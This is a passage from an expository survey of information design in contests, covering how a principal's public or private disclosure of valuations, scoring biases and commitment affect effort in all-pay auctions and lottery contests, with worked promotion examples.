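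Chi and colleagues instead keep two valuations and allow any number of players, whose valuations depend on a common unknown such as the kind of year. The prize again goes to a player with the highest valuation, and nobody makes a profit, when d equals the probability that a low player has no high rivals divided by the probability that a high player has none. This ratio rises with the number of players. In the example with α and β at 70%, it is 1.38 for two candidates, 1.76 for three and 2.04 for four. Since d is 2, adding a fourth candidate takes the contest past the ridge, and low candidates sometimes beat high ones.

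Whether disclosing valuations raises effort can depend on the number of players. *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Affiliated Values* (Chen, Serena and Wang, 2019) compares full disclosure with none when valuations are positively correlated. Full disclosure lowers expected total effort with two players, but tends to raise it when there are many players and the correlation is strong. A result from Chi and colleagues suggests why. If the correlation is strong enough, players with low valuations who don't know their rivals' valuations keep winning a noticeable share of contests, however many players take part. When valuations are public, players with low valuations drop out whenever at least two rivals have high valuations, and total effort equals the high valuation.

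## Public announcements, private signals and favouring one contestant

In the all-pay auction with independent valuations of 1 and 2, the best public announcement raised total effort from 1.25 to 1.438. The firm could also use private signals, sending each candidate a message that the other does not see. Private signals give the principal more options than public ones, because the principal can still tell both players the same thing.

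Private signals are harder to analyse, because a candidate's best effort depends on what they think the rival has heard. A candidate who believes the rival is weak should work less if the rival has given up than if the rival still sees a chance. The concave closure requires a single shared belief, so it no longer gives the best signal.

### Private tips in an all-pay auction

In *Information Disclosure in Contests*, Chen studies a simple case in which the principal privately sends each player a signal about whether the rival's valuation is high or low. The signals are equally accurate for both players and both valuations, and one can be wrong when the other is right. When valuations are 1 or 2 with equal probability, Chen's equilibrium gives the following results.

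| Accuracy of the tips | Total effort | Contestants' surplus | Value lost when a low player beats a high one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 1.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 65% | 1.138 | 0.613 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.070 | 0.600 | 0.080 |
| 100% | 1.125 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

Chen proves that this pattern is general. Any tips that are more than 50% accurate reduce total effort, and informative but imperfect tips leave the players better off than either no tips or full disclosure.

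When signals are 65% accurate, players whose signal indicates a rival with the same valuation work harder. High-valuation players exert average effort of 1.21 instead of 1, and low-valuation players 0.33 instead of 0.25. Players whose signal indicates a rival with a different valuation reduce their effort by more, to 0.67 for high-valuation players and 0.06 for low-valuation players. Chen (2017), in *Spying in Contests*, finds a similar pattern when players pay to learn about each other: a player's effort never falls as the player becomes more confident that the rival has the same valuation.

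A public "equal" message makes both players confident that the contest is even, whereas private signals often encourage one player while the other relaxes or loses hope. Private signals also let low players make a profit, which no public signal in Chen's model does, because a low player who is correctly told that the rival is low may face one who has wrongly been told "high" and is barely trying.

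A principal who cares about the contestants' welfare might therefore use private tips, but they are not always the best choice. In the example above, the public signal that is best for the contestants gives them a combined surplus of 1, well above anything the tips achieve. But if only 20% of contestants have a high valuation, tips that are 70% accurate give them a combined surplus of 0.46, compared with 0.40 under the best public signal.

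Chen's result does not show that private communication always lowers effort, because the tips are independent of each other and concern only the rival, so the principal cannot coordinate what the two players hear. Kuang's finding that private messages add nothing in a two-player all-pay auction is broader, but it too shows only that privacy cannot help, not that it lowers effort, since a principal can always send identical messages. The independence of valuations also matters. When valuations are independent, full disclosure gives the contestants the same surplus as no disclosure, whereas Chen and colleagues find that it always raises their payoffs when valuations are positively correlated.

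### Recommendations that players want to follow

To find the best private signal of any form, the principal needs to consider only signals that recommend an action to each player. Suppose a signal leads a player to work after either of two messages. The principal could replace both with the recommendation "work", and the player would follow it, because working was best in either case. The principal therefore only has to choose how often to recommend each combination of actions for each true set of valuations.

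The recommendations must satisfy an obedience condition. For every player, every recommendation it may receive and every alternative action,

Expected payoff from the recommended action ≥ expected payoff from the alternative

Each player works out these payoffs from its own valuation, its recommendation and the principal's rule, assuming that the other players obey. A rule that meets this condition is called a Bayes correlated equilibrium. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) shows that such rules describe exactly the outcomes that can arise when players may receive information beyond what they already have. With a finite number of actions, finding the best rule is a linear programme, because the obedience conditions and the principal's expected payoff are both linear in the rule's probabilities.

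*The Secret Behind The Tortoise and the Hare* (Melo Ponce 2020, first circulated in 2018) applies this method to a contest in which players can only work or shirk. Each player knows whether it is weak or strong but doesn't know its rival's type. Working costs both types the same. The player with the higher output wins, and a strong player beats a weak one unless the strong player shirks and the weak one works. The principal wants as much output as possible.

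In one of Melo Ponce's examples, each of two players is equally likely to be weak or strong, and working costs a third of the prize. A weak player produces 3 if it shirks and 5 if it works, and a strong player produces 4 or 7. If the principal says nothing, weak players work a sixth of the time and strong players five-sixths, for an expected total output of 9.83. Under full disclosure, both players always work if they are the same type. If their types differ, the weak player works a third of the time and the strong player two-thirds. Expected total output across all pairings rises to 10.83.

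The best rule raises this to 11.50. The principal recommends work to both players whenever they are equally able. When they differ, it always recommends work to the strong player but does so only half the time to the weak one. Each player has a reason to obey:

- A weak player told to work thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is also weak. Working then wins the prize a third of the time, which just covers its cost.
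- A weak player told to shirk knows that its rival is strong and will work, so working would be wasted.
- A strong player always hears "work" and so learns nothing. It works because the rival may be strong, or may be a weak player who has been encouraged.

The strong player must not find out when the principal has told the weak player to shirk. If it found out, it would shirk too and still win, and the weak player would then want to work.

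Melo Ponce finds that the best recommendations are private and only partly informative unless the prize is so large that everyone works anyway. Weak and strong players usually receive different treatment, and their messages are mostly correlated. In this example, though, the principal could get the same output with public announcements. It would announce "lower division" whenever both players are weak and for half of the uneven pairs, and "upper division" for all other pairs. Everyone works in the lower division, but only strong players work in the upper division. Every pair therefore behaves as it would under the private rule, so this behaviour does not require privacy, even though recommendations that differ between players do.

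Privacy does help when working costs three-eighths of the prize instead of a third. The best private rule then yields 11.33 and the best public one 11.27. Full disclosure yields 10.81, so most of the gain over it still comes from revealing only part of the information.

Both figures assume that players choose the equilibrium the principal prefers. In the original example, a weak player told to work is indifferent between working and not working, and in another equilibrium it works only a third of the time when told to. Output then falls to 10.50, less than under full disclosure, although Melo Ponce states that every equilibrium of the best rule beats full disclosure. The principal can avoid this problem with little loss of output. If it tells weak players to work in 49% of uneven contests instead of 50%, those told to work strictly prefer to do so, the bad equilibria disappear and output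 is 11.49.

A principal who also sets the prize can use information to save money. With even odds and no messages, a prize worth four times the cost of working makes everyone work and raises output to 12. Under Melo Ponce's conditions, a smaller prize combined with partial information is more profitable in this example if working costs a player more than half a unit of output.

### Why private signals help in one contest and hurt in the other

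Melo Ponce allows any signal, while Chen allows only independent tips of equal accuracy, but this difference does not explain why Melo Ponce finds a gain and Chen finds a loss. If the principal in Melo Ponce's example used Chen's tips with 70% accuracy, strong players would always work, and weak players would work whenever they heard that their rival was weak. Expected output would be 11.00, compared with 9.83 under silence. The wider choice of signals accounts only for the rise from 11.00 to 11.50.

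It also doesn't matter that Melo Ponce's principal counts output instead of effort. The average number of players who work is 1 when the principal says nothing, 1.5 with the tips and 1.75 under the best rule.

The results are opposite mainly because the models give players different effort choices. In an all-pay auction, a strong player who expects a weak rival can reduce its effort gradually. In Melo Ponce's contest, it must either work fully or shirk and risk losing to a weak player who works. A small change in beliefs can therefore make a player switch from shirking to working, and further good news cannot make a working player reduce its effort slightly. Chen's result seems the better guide for a sales contest with flexible hours, and Melo Ponce's for a choice such as whether to enter a training programme.

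### Informing one contestant and favouring the other

A principal who informs only one player usually gives that player an advantage, but can compensate the other through the scoring. *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal who can do both in an all-pay auction. The prize is worth the same to both players, but neither knows its value. Before receiving a signal about that value, the principal commits to sharing the signal with both players, one of them or neither. The principal also sets a scoring bias, a number that multiplies one player's effort before the principal compares it with the other's.

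Suppose that the senior post is equally likely to come with a large budget or without one. It is worth 16 to either candidate with the large budget and 1 without it. The candidates are equally able, and the firm knows the budget. These are the equilibrium results.

| Policy | Total effort | Winner's expected effort |
|---|---|---|
| Equal information, equal scoring | 8.50 | 5.67 |
| A alone learns the budget, equal scoring | 4.75 | 3.79 |
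| Neither learns it, B's effort counts double | 4.25 | 3.19 |
| A alone learns it, B's effort counts double | 8.00 | 6.00 |

Either form of favouritism is harmful by itself, but together they give the highest winner's effort. If only A learns that the budget is large, A knows that the post is worth 16, while B still values it at the average of 8.5. B never exerts more effort than 8.5, so A doesn't need to either and keeps a large profit. Doubling B's score forces A to raise its effort to as much as 16 to be sure of winning. If the budget is small, A gives up, but B doesn't know this and still exerts an average effort of 4, so the firm gets a reasonably hard-working winner.

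Total effort is still lower than under equal treatment. With equal information and scoring, the candidates' expected total effort equals the expected value of the post. Under the combined policy, B wins unopposed when the budget is small, which leaves B an expected surplus of 0.5.

Deng and colleagues prove that when players have different costs, total effort is highest if they have the same information and the bias exactly offsets the cost difference. If player 1's effort costs c₁ per unit and player 2's costs a lower c₂, player 2's effort should count c₂/c₁ times as much as player 1's. Total effort is the same whether both players learn the signal or neither does.

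The answer can change if the principal wants the winner's effort to be as high as possible. Let m be the probability of good news, and H and L the expected value of the prize after good and bad news. Informing only player 1, the weaker player, is best if

m × H > (2 + 2c₂/c₁) × L

Player 2's effort should then count c₂/(mc₁) times, which is more than is needed to offset the cost difference alone. In the promotion example, the left-hand side is 8 and the right-hand side is 4. Good news must be likely enough and valuable enough to make up for the informed player's withdrawal after bad news. A large difference in ability makes the condition easier to meet, because the stronger player stays in the contest and the principal loses little when the weaker one withdraws.

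The principal should consider informing the stronger player instead if it wants the highest effort, whoever wins. For example, a firm may award a prize to one design but use another. Deng and colleagues mention Netflix, which ran a contest to improve its recommendations and did not adopt the winner's algorithm. Informing the stronger player requires handicapping that player heavily, so they often lose despite having worked harder, which matters if the firm can use only the winner's work. Deng and colleagues derive exactly when this policy is better than equal treatment, but rely partly on numerical checks to show that no other policy does better.

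The principal can also choose how informative the signal is. This doesn't change the maximum total effort, but a vague signal can produce a higher winner's effort than an exact one. If the post is worth either 1 or 8, informing A exactly and doubling B's score produces a winner's effort of 3.00, the same as equal treatment. The firm can raise this to 3.01 by giving A good news whenever the post is worth 8 and half the time when it is worth 1, while favouring B less.

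Deng and colleagues do not let the principal send different signals to the two players, although doing so might work even better. An earlier version, *Information Favoritism and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023), finds that the main results also hold for a common kind of correlated signal, and that informing one player can serve the aims of affirmative action.

### When a newcomer's skill is unknown

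The principal in that model creates an information gap and uses the scoring to offset it, but in many contests the gap already exists. Clark and Kundu (2021), in *Competitive balance*, consider a lottery contest between an incumbent and a newcomer for a prize worth 1 to each. Everyone knows the incumbent's skill, but only the newcomer knows its own. The principal commits to a public signal about the newcomer's skill, such as an aptitude test with published results, and must set a scoring bias before anyone sees those results.

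Let s be the newcomer's skill relative to the incumbent's and α the bias, so that each unit of the newcomer's effort counts αs times. The principal wants to maximise effort before skill and bias multiply it. If both types of newcomer compete,

Total effort under full disclosure = E[2αs/(1 + αs)²]

Total effort under no disclosure = 2α × (E[1/√s]/(α + E[1/s]))²

where E is the average over the newcomer's possible skills. Suppose that the newcomer is either half or twice as skilled as the incumbent. With no bias, the incumbent works equally hard against either type, and total effort is 0.444 whatever the principal reveals. This is the same balance as in Zhang and Zhou's model when A's valuation equals the geometric mean of B's two possible valuations.

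A bias upsets the balance. If the newcomer's effort counts 1.625 times, the incumbent spends 0.247 against a newcomer it knows to be weak and 0.180 against one it knows to be strong. A bias against the newcomer reverses the order. The best disclosure policy therefore depends on the bias already in place:

- With a mild bias against the newcomer, the principal should disclose everything.
- With a bias in the newcomer's favour of up to 4, it should disclose nothing.
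- Between 4 and 7, it should disclose either part of the information or nothing, depending on the prior, and from 7 upwards it should disclose everything.

If the bias against the newcomer is very strong, a weak newcomer may give up, and partial disclosure or silence can again be best. Clark and Kundu show, however, that a principal who can choose the bias should either favour the newcomer and say nothing or favour the incumbent and reveal everything, which avoids all the cases that call for partial disclosure.

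| Chance that the newcomer is weak | Best bias on the newcomer's effort | Best disclosure | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.65 | Full | 0.461 |
| 75% | 1.625 | None | 0.471 |

The principal should disclose whether the newcomer is strong when the chance that it is weak is below about 42%, and stay silent when that chance is higher. Above the threshold, favouring the newcomer usually makes the contest more even. The principal should then stay silent because the incumbent would be discouraged if it learned that a rival with a scoring advantage was also strong. Below the threshold, the newcomer is probably strong, so the principal should favour the incumbent. This gives the incumbent a chance of beating a strong newcomer, so it works harder when it learns that it faces one.

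So a firm that adopts a scoring rule to help newcomers should not automatically publish their test results. With the bias of 1.625 in the second case, publishing them would lower total effort from 0.471 to 0.461. Clark and Kundu find that a bias that multiplies effort can raise the total, but that the best head start, a fixed number of points added to one player's score, is zero under either disclosure policy.

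The remaining loss arises because the firm must set the bias before it sees the test results. If it could wait, it would publish the results and weight the newcomer's effort by 2 if the newcomer was weak and by one half if the newcomer was strong. The contest would then always be even, and total effort would be 0.5.

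## Telling contestants what the prize is worth to them

In most of the contests so far, each player knew its own valuation. Suppose instead that neither candidate for promotion knows their own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and the firm decides how much to tell each candidate privately about their own.

### Why only expected valuations matter

A candidate's payoff is their valuation times their chance of winning, minus their effort. If a message about a candidate's own valuation reveals nothing about the rival or the rival's message, it doesn't change the candidate's chance of winning at any given effort. The candidate then chooses effort using only their average valuation given the message, called the posterior mean. For example, a candidate who is certain that the post is worth 2.5 exerts the same effort as one who thinks it is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4.

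The principal therefore needs to consider only the distribution of posterior means that a signal produces. These means must average to the prior mean and cannot be more spread out than the valuations. More exactly, it must be possible to obtain the distribution of valuations by adding noise to the posterior means, where the noise averages zero at each mean. A theorem of the statistician David Blackwell shows that this is the only restriction. For instance, if valuations are 1 or 4 with equal probability, a signal that is right two-thirds of the time produces posterior means of 2 and 3.

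### The theorem for classic auctions

Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, find the revenue-maximizing signal for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Their motivating case is online advertising, where a website knows more about a visitor than the advertisers bidding to reach them do. The seller must use the same rule for every bidder and inform each one independently. Bidders do best to bid their posterior means, so the seller's revenue is the second-highest posterior mean.

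The result carries over to the all-pay auction through revenue equivalence. In both auctions, the bidder with the highest posterior mean wins. If a bidder's posterior mean rises slightly, their expected payoff rises by that amount times their chance of winning, which is the same in both auctions. A bidder who values the prize at zero earns nothing in either, so every bidder has the same expected payoff in both and therefore pays the same on average. Expected total effort in the all-pay auction is then the expected second-highest posterior mean. If two candidates with valuations of 1 or 4 each learn their own, the lower valuation is 1 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4, so expected total effort is 1.75.

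With two contestants, the principal should reveal nothing. Both contestants then expect a valuation of 2.5, and total effort is 2.5. Any informative signal sometimes gives them different posterior means, and the lower of the two independent posterior means averages less than 2.5.

With three or more contestants, the principal should tell each contestant its exact valuation if that valuation is below a cutoff, and otherwise only that it is above the cutoff. The cutoff's percentile depends on the number of contestants but not on how valuations are distributed.

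| Contestants | Valuations to reveal | Average number of contestants in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 2.00 |
| 3 | Lowest 25% | 2.25 |
| 4 | Lowest 46% | 2.15 |
| 5 | Lowest 58% | 2.08 |
| 10 | Lowest 81% | 1.93 |

As the number of contestants grows, the average number in the pool falls towards 1.79. The principal always wants about two contestants at the top who believe they are equally matched.

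### Efficiency against rents

Suppose three candidates compete in an all-pay auction, with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 4. The best signal reveals valuations below 1 and pools the rest, whose average is 2.5.

| What each candidate learns | Total effort | Value of the post to the winner | Candidates' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Their own valuation | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
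| Their valuation if it is below 1 | 2.21 | 2.47 | 0.26 |
| Their valuation if it is above 2 | 1.88 | 2.94 | 1.06 |

When candidates know their own valuations, the post is more likely to go to the one who values it most, which increases the value that the firm can turn into effort. But candidates also keep some of that value. A candidate who knows that their valuation is 3.8 expects to beat both rivals with effort well below 3.8, and economists call the resulting profit an information rent. In this example, full disclosure raises efficiency by exactly as much as it raises rents, so the firm does no better than if it disclosed nothing.

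Partial disclosure does better because candidates with the highest valuations earn the largest rents. A candidate with a low valuation rarely wins, so telling them their valuation leaves them little rent and stops them from taking the post from someone who values it more. Pooling the high valuations means that the top candidates usually face a rival with the same posterior mean, so they compete away their profit. The best signal for the candidates instead pools the bottom half of valuations and reveals the top half, as in the last row.

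The reason the cutoff doesn't depend on the distribution becomes clear when the principal lowers it slightly. If the second-highest valuation was just below the old cutoff, it now joins the pool, and the second-highest posterior mean jumps to the pool's average. On the other hand, the new members lower that average, which costs the principal something whenever the second-highest valuation was already in the pool. Both effects are proportional to the gap between the pool's average and the valuation at the cutoff, so the gap cancels out. Let q be the share of valuations below the cutoff and S(q) the probability that the second-highest of N valuations is among them, which is Nq^(N−1) − (N−1)q^N. The best cutoff satisfies

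(1 − q) × S′(q) = 1 − S(q)

With three contestants, this reduces to 6q = 1 + 2q, so q is one quarter.

The size of the gain depends on the distribution of valuations. Bergemann and colleagues show that it can range from nothing to an arbitrarily large multiple of the revenue under full disclosure. With many bidders, it remains substantial only if very high valuations are fairly common. They note that treating bidders alike is known to be optimal only for two or three bidders. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) derives the same policy from a broader model in which a seller allocates goods of different quality, with a bidder's chance of winning taking the place of quality.

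A reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, gives the seller a reason to create a second pool. The seller can pool some valuations just below the reserve with some above it, so that their average equals the reserve. This can lead bidders who would otherwise have stayed out to bid.

The theorem assumes that bidders start with no private information. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) extends it to bidders who already know the range in which their valuation lies. With two bidders, the seller should still reveal nothing more. If three bidders know only whether they are in the top quarter, the seller should reveal valuations in the lowest 37.5% of the distribution, pool those between that point and the top quarter, and tell bidders in the top quarter nothing more. In the promotion example with three candidates, this gives total effort of 2.04. The candidates'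 existing knowledge therefore removes most of the firm's gain from partial disclosure, because the firm cannot hide from candidates in the top quarter that they are there.

### When contestants can check for themselves

When a message pools high valuations, the contestants who receive it still have a reason to learn their exact valuations. A candidate told only that her valuation is "above 1" might ask a former holder of the post what the job is like. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (Tian, 2026) adds this possibility to the second-price auction. After hearing the seller's message, each bidder secretly chooses how hard to investigate. More effort costs more but makes the bidder more likely to learn the valuation exactly.

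When bidders can investigate their valuations, posterior means alone no longer determine what they do. A bidder told that her valuation is certainly 2.5 has the same posterior mean as one told that it is equally likely to be 1 or 4, but only the second has a reason to investigate. This incentive also depends on what rivals know, so the seller has to work out how much bidders investigate in equilibrium before comparing policies. Tian proves that a symmetric equilibrium exists and is unique when the marginal cost of investigating increases with the amount of investigation.

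The counterexample has three bidders, valuations spread evenly over an interval, and a cost of investigating proportional to the square of the probability of learning the truth. Tian finds the best policy with a single high pool when bidders can investigate, then proves that replacing the pool's one message with two high messages yields more revenue. The policy from the original theorem also fails in some cases with only two possible valuations.

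The cost of checking one's valuation changes both the best cutoff and the best number of pools. Suppose again that valuations lie between 0 and 4, and that learning one's valuation with probability e costs 0.2e². With the original cutoff of 1, bidders in the pool learn their valuation 55% of the time, and revenue falls from 2.21 to 2.068. The best cutoff for a single pool rises to about 1.46, which gives revenue of 2.075. If checking costs a tenth as much, the best single pool starts at about 3.05 and yields 2.004, while two adjoining pools, from 2.16 to 3.16 and from 3.16 to 4, yield 2.007. Because each of the two pools covers a narrower range than one combined pool would, its members have less to learn. They check about 60% of the time, compared with 68% in the best single pool.

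Those differences are small, and when checking costs this little, no pooling policy of this kind does much better than full disclosure, which yields 2. The theorem's exact recipe is therefore fragile, but a seller who follows it may not lose much by overlooking the second pool. A seller who ignores checking altogether can lose more, since most of the expected gain from pooling may disappear. The same concern applies to all-pay contests, because revenue equivalence makes a bidder's gain from learning its valuation the same in both auctions. Tian does not identify the best policy among all possible signals.

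### When a leader makes the trailing player's effort more productive

Revenue equivalence does not apply to lottery contests, because the contestant with the highest posterior mean doesn't always win. In a lottery contest between two contestants with valuations of 1 or 4, total effort is 1.25 if neither knows their own valuation and 1.025 if each learns it privately. Withholding information therefore produces more effort than full private disclosure here too.

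Sorokin and Matros argue that this preference for silence comes from suppression, which means that effort from the player who is ahead makes the other's effort less productive. In a patent race with strong patents, for example, more research by the leading firm shuts its rival out. Some contests may have the opposite property, which Sorokin and Matros call empowerment. If discoveries leak, the leader's research may make the rival's research more productive. Similarly, a cyclist in front shelters the one behind from the wind.

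To compare the two cases, Sorokin and Matros use a contest between two players for a prize worth 1. If a player exerts effort x and the rival exerts y, the player wins with probability

1/2 + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy)

Here c is the return on the first bit of effort, b governs how quickly the return falls, and a governs how one player's effort affects the return on the other's effort. The contest has suppression if a is positive and empowerment if a is negative. As in Serena's model, the players differ in cost per unit of effort instead of valuation. Each player's cost is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the principal decides how much each player learns about its own cost.

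A player adds effort until the average return on a little more equals its expected cost θ:

c − 2bx + a(2x × E[y] − E[y²]) = θ

A player's return on effort depends on both the average of the rival's effort, y, and the average of its square, E[y²]. Information makes players who expect low costs work harder and those who expect high costs work less, so each player faces a more variable rival. This raises E[y²] even if average effort stays the same. When a is positive, a higher E[y²] lowers everyone's return on effort, because an unusually hard-working rival reduces the return by more than an unusually lazy one increases it. When a is negative, a higher E[y²] raises the return.

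Solving the condition for both players gives average effort per player in closed form. Let D stand for b² − a(c − average cost), and let σ² be the variance of the players' expected costs after they hear their messages:

Average effort = [b − √((D + √(D² + a²σ²))/2)] / a

The signal affects this formula only through σ². Disclosing nothing makes σ² zero, and full disclosure makes it equal to the variance of the true costs. As σ² increases, effort steadily falls if a is positive and rises if a is negative, so either full disclosure or no disclosure is always best. At a = 0, information has no effect on average effort.

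Suppose b and c are both 1, the average cost is 1/2, and the variance of costs is 1/8. Average effort per player is then as follows.

| What players learn about their own costs | Suppression (a = 0.5) | Neither (a = 0) | Empowerment (a = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (σ² = 0) | 0.268 | 0.250 | 0.236 |
| Part (σ² = 1/16) | 0.262 | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Everything (σ² = 1/8) | 0.256 | 0.250 | 0.242 |

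Full disclosure reduces effort by 4.4% under suppression and raises it by 2.4% under empowerment. The loss grows as suppression gets stronger. At a = 1, average effort is 0.293 with no disclosure and 0.254 with full disclosure.

### How far the formula reaches

The expression for the chance of winning is a polynomial, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1 when the players' efforts are very different. Sorokin and Matros therefore truncate it at 0 and 1. The formula for average effort ignores this truncation and the fact that effort cannot be negative. Under strong suppression, the formula would assign negative effort to players with high costs, but in the actual contest these players drop out.

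Neither problem affects the example with two equally likely costs, 0.146 and 0.854, which have the required average and variance. At a = 0.5 with full disclosure, the players exert effort of 0.459 and 0.053, and the stronger one wins 70% of their contests. Dropout begins when a reaches about 1.17. At a = 1.5, the high-cost player makes no effort under full disclosure, and disclosing nothing is still better, with average effort of 0.333 instead of 0.267. But Sorokin and Matros do not prove this in general. Their disclosure result applies to the actual contest only if all players remain active and truncation does not affect the equilibrium under every signal the principal could use. Under empowerment nobody drops out, so only truncation needs checking.

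The model also has only two players. An all-pay auction is the extreme case of suppression, but the auction theorem shows that with three contestants the best policy reveals some valuations. A principal with more than two contestants therefore cannot choose a disclosure policy from the sign of a alone.

Sorokin and Matros give plausible examples of real contests with empowerment, including sports leagues that award the best new players to the weakest teams, but they do not estimate *a* for any of them. In the patent race, the leak that helps the trailing firm may also reduce the patent's value, an effect the model leaves out by holding the prize fixed. The clearest practical conclusion is that evidence from lottery contests and all-pay auctions cannot establish that information discourages effort in contests generally.

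### Messages that depend on both valuations

Bergemann and colleagues, like Sorokin and Matros, require independent signals that inform each player only about their own valuation. Antsygina and Teteryatnikova (2023), in *Optimal information disclosure in contests with stochastic prize valuations*, drop this restriction for an all-pay auction in which contestants do not know their own valuations. The principal commits to a signal about the pair of valuations and chooses whether its messages are public or private.

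They find that the principal should send private, slightly positively correlated messages that never fully reveal the valuations when these differ. If the messages must be public, the principal should keep the contestants' beliefs about the two valuations symmetric. Saying nothing does this, so it is optimal among public policies, but announcing the exact valuations is not.

The promotion example with two candidates shows how a firm can do better by sending private messages than by saying nothing. Each candidate's valuation is independently 1 or 4 with equal probability. When the valuations differ, the firm sends "high" to the candidate at 4 and "low" to the one at 1 with probability 10/13. Otherwise, including whenever the valuations match, it tosses a coin to choose one of the two messages and sends it to both candidates. Overall, the candidates receive the same message 62% of the time.

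A candidate who hears "high" has a posterior mean of 3.08, and one who hears "low" has a posterior mean of 1.92. In equilibrium, a "low" candidate spends between 0 and 1.54, and a "high" candidate spends between 1.54 and 3.08. The "high" candidate makes no profit because the rival has probably heard "high" as well.

| What the firm does | Total effort | Value of the post to the winner | Candidates' surplus |
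|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Tells each candidate their own valuation privately | 1.75 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| Announces both valuations publicly | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.50 |
| Sends the correlated private messages | 3.08 | 3.08 | 0 |

The correlated messages raise total effort by 23% compared with silence. Like full disclosure, they make the post more likely to go to the candidate who values it more, but they leave the candidates no rent. The same balance occurs on the ridge in the all-pay auctions with correlated valuations, but here the firm creates the correlation itself. Independent signals cannot achieve this balance, which is why silence is optimal for two bidders in the auction theorem.

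The all-or-nothing result of Sorokin and Matros depends on the same restriction. In their model, a signal matters only through the variance of expected costs, and effort always moves in one direction as that variance rises. Once messages can be correlated, a message also changes what a player believes about the rival's message, so the variance alone no longer describes the signal.

Public messages can't use correlation in this way, because both candidates hear the same thing. If a public message makes one candidate's expected valuation higher than the other's, the weaker candidate is discouraged and the stronger one keeps a profit. The firm could announce whether the valuations match, and even what they are if they do, without reducing average effort, as long as it doesn't reveal which candidate values the prize more when they differ. Total effort would then be 4 if both valuations are high,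 1 if both are low and 2.5 if they differ. The average is 2.5, the same as if the firm said nothing.

Private messages also require that candidates do not share what they learn. In *Optimal information disclosure in contests with communication* (Antsygina, 2026), the principal chooses whether contestants learn their valuations publicly, privately or not at all, and those who learn privately can then exchange truthful messages. They do so if and only if their valuations are positively correlated. Suppose that the two candidates' valuations, still 1 or 4, match 80% of the time. If each learns only their own, total effort is 2.80 and neither makes a profit. If they then tell each other, total effort falls to 2.13 and their combined surplus rises to 0.60, because candidates who find that their valuations differ no longer compete hard. The firm does better to tell them nothing, since they then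 have no information to share and total effort is 2.50.

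## When the principal cannot commit or is not believed

Most of the results so far assume that the principal can commit. In models of cheap talk, which *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) contrasts with information design, the principal sees the facts before deciding what to say. The usual defence of this assumption rests on reputation and disclosure laws. Its strength depends on what the firm would gain by breaking its rule and whether the candidates would notice.

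### What the firm wants to say after reading the file

In the lottery contest, total effort rises with A's effort, so after reading B's file the firm prefers whichever message makes A work hardest. If B's valuation can be 1 or 4, that message is "weak" when A's valuation is 1, and "strong" when A's valuation is 3, which is above the geometric mean of B's two possible valuations. The firm prefers the same message whatever B's valuation turns out to be. If A's valuation is 3 and the firm has promised to disclose everything but finds that B is weak, total effort will be 0.75 if the firm tells the truth, and 0.857 if it says "strong" and A believes it. If A expects the firm to lie, A ignores the announcement, and the firm does no better than if it had said nothing.

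The temptation to lie is greater in the all-pay auction. When A's valuation is 1, telling A that a strong B is weak would raise total effort from 0.625 to 1.5.

A firm that can prove what the file shows ends up disclosing everything, because A draws the right conclusion from its silence.

| Expected total effort | Lottery contest, A at 1 | Lottery contest, A at 3 | All-pay auction, A at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
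| The firm can commit | 0.692 (silence) | 1.232 (disclosure) | 0.813 (disclosure) |
| It cannot commit and has no proof | 0.692 | 1.174 | 0.719 |
| It cannot commit but has proof | 0.650 | 1.232 | 0.813 |

So a firm that wants to disclose B's valuation needs either commitment or proof. A firm that wants to stay silent needs commitment only if it has proof, and it can avoid that need if A knows it never collected any.

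*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) identifies a wide class of problems in which voluntary disclosure can achieve nearly the same payoffs as information design. It assumes that the sender never prefers a fully informed receiver to an uninformed one. The lottery contest with A at 1 doesn't fit, because a firm that finds a weak B wants A to know. Even where the result applies, the sender may end up in an equilibrium that leaves it worse off than if it had no evidence.

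Partly informative rules are harder to keep than simple ones. For example, Serena's best rule for two private valuations reveals them only when both are high. If each valuation is either 1 or 4, a firm that finds that both candidates have low valuations would rather break the rule and tell them, because their total effort would rise from 0.428 to 0.500. Candidates would then infer from silence that their valuations differ, and expected total effort would fall from 1.069 to 1.025, the same as under full disclosure.

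### Whether the candidates would notice

Contestant A cannot check the rule behind a single announcement, but employees who watch many promotions can count how often the firm says "strong". *Credible Persuasion* (2022) uses this idea to test whether a policy is credible. The sender may reassign messages but must keep each one as frequent as it promised, just as a university that has announced its proportion of A grades cannot give an A to every student. A policy passes if the sender cannot gain from any such reassignment. In many settings, no informative policy passes.

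Full disclosure of B's valuation does pass the test in the examples where disclosure is optimal. In the lottery contest with A at 3, swapping the two labels would lower expected total effort from 1.232 to 1.179. The swap makes A work harder against a weak B and less hard against a strong one, but A's effort adds more to the total when B is strong. In the all-pay auction with A at 1, the swap leaves expected total effort at 0.813, so the firm gains nothing.

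The best public signal for an all-pay auction with two private valuations is far from credible if the firm cannot commit to it. When valuations are independently 1 or 2 with equal probability, the firm is supposed to say "equal" about all matching pairs and half of the pairs that differ. It could instead say "equal" about every pair that differs and "unequal" about every pair of low valuations. Total effort would rise from 1.438 to 1.625 for as long as the candidates trusted the rule. Both messages would be as frequent as before, so an employee could detect the change only by comparing the announcements with the files on the candidates' valuations.

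Reputation can also fail because the firm has other ways of learning about B. The sender in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) can commit to a public experiment but cannot promise not to run private ones. For example, a firm might publish an outside assessor's report as promised, but also privately commission a second report and show it to A only if doing so helps the firm.

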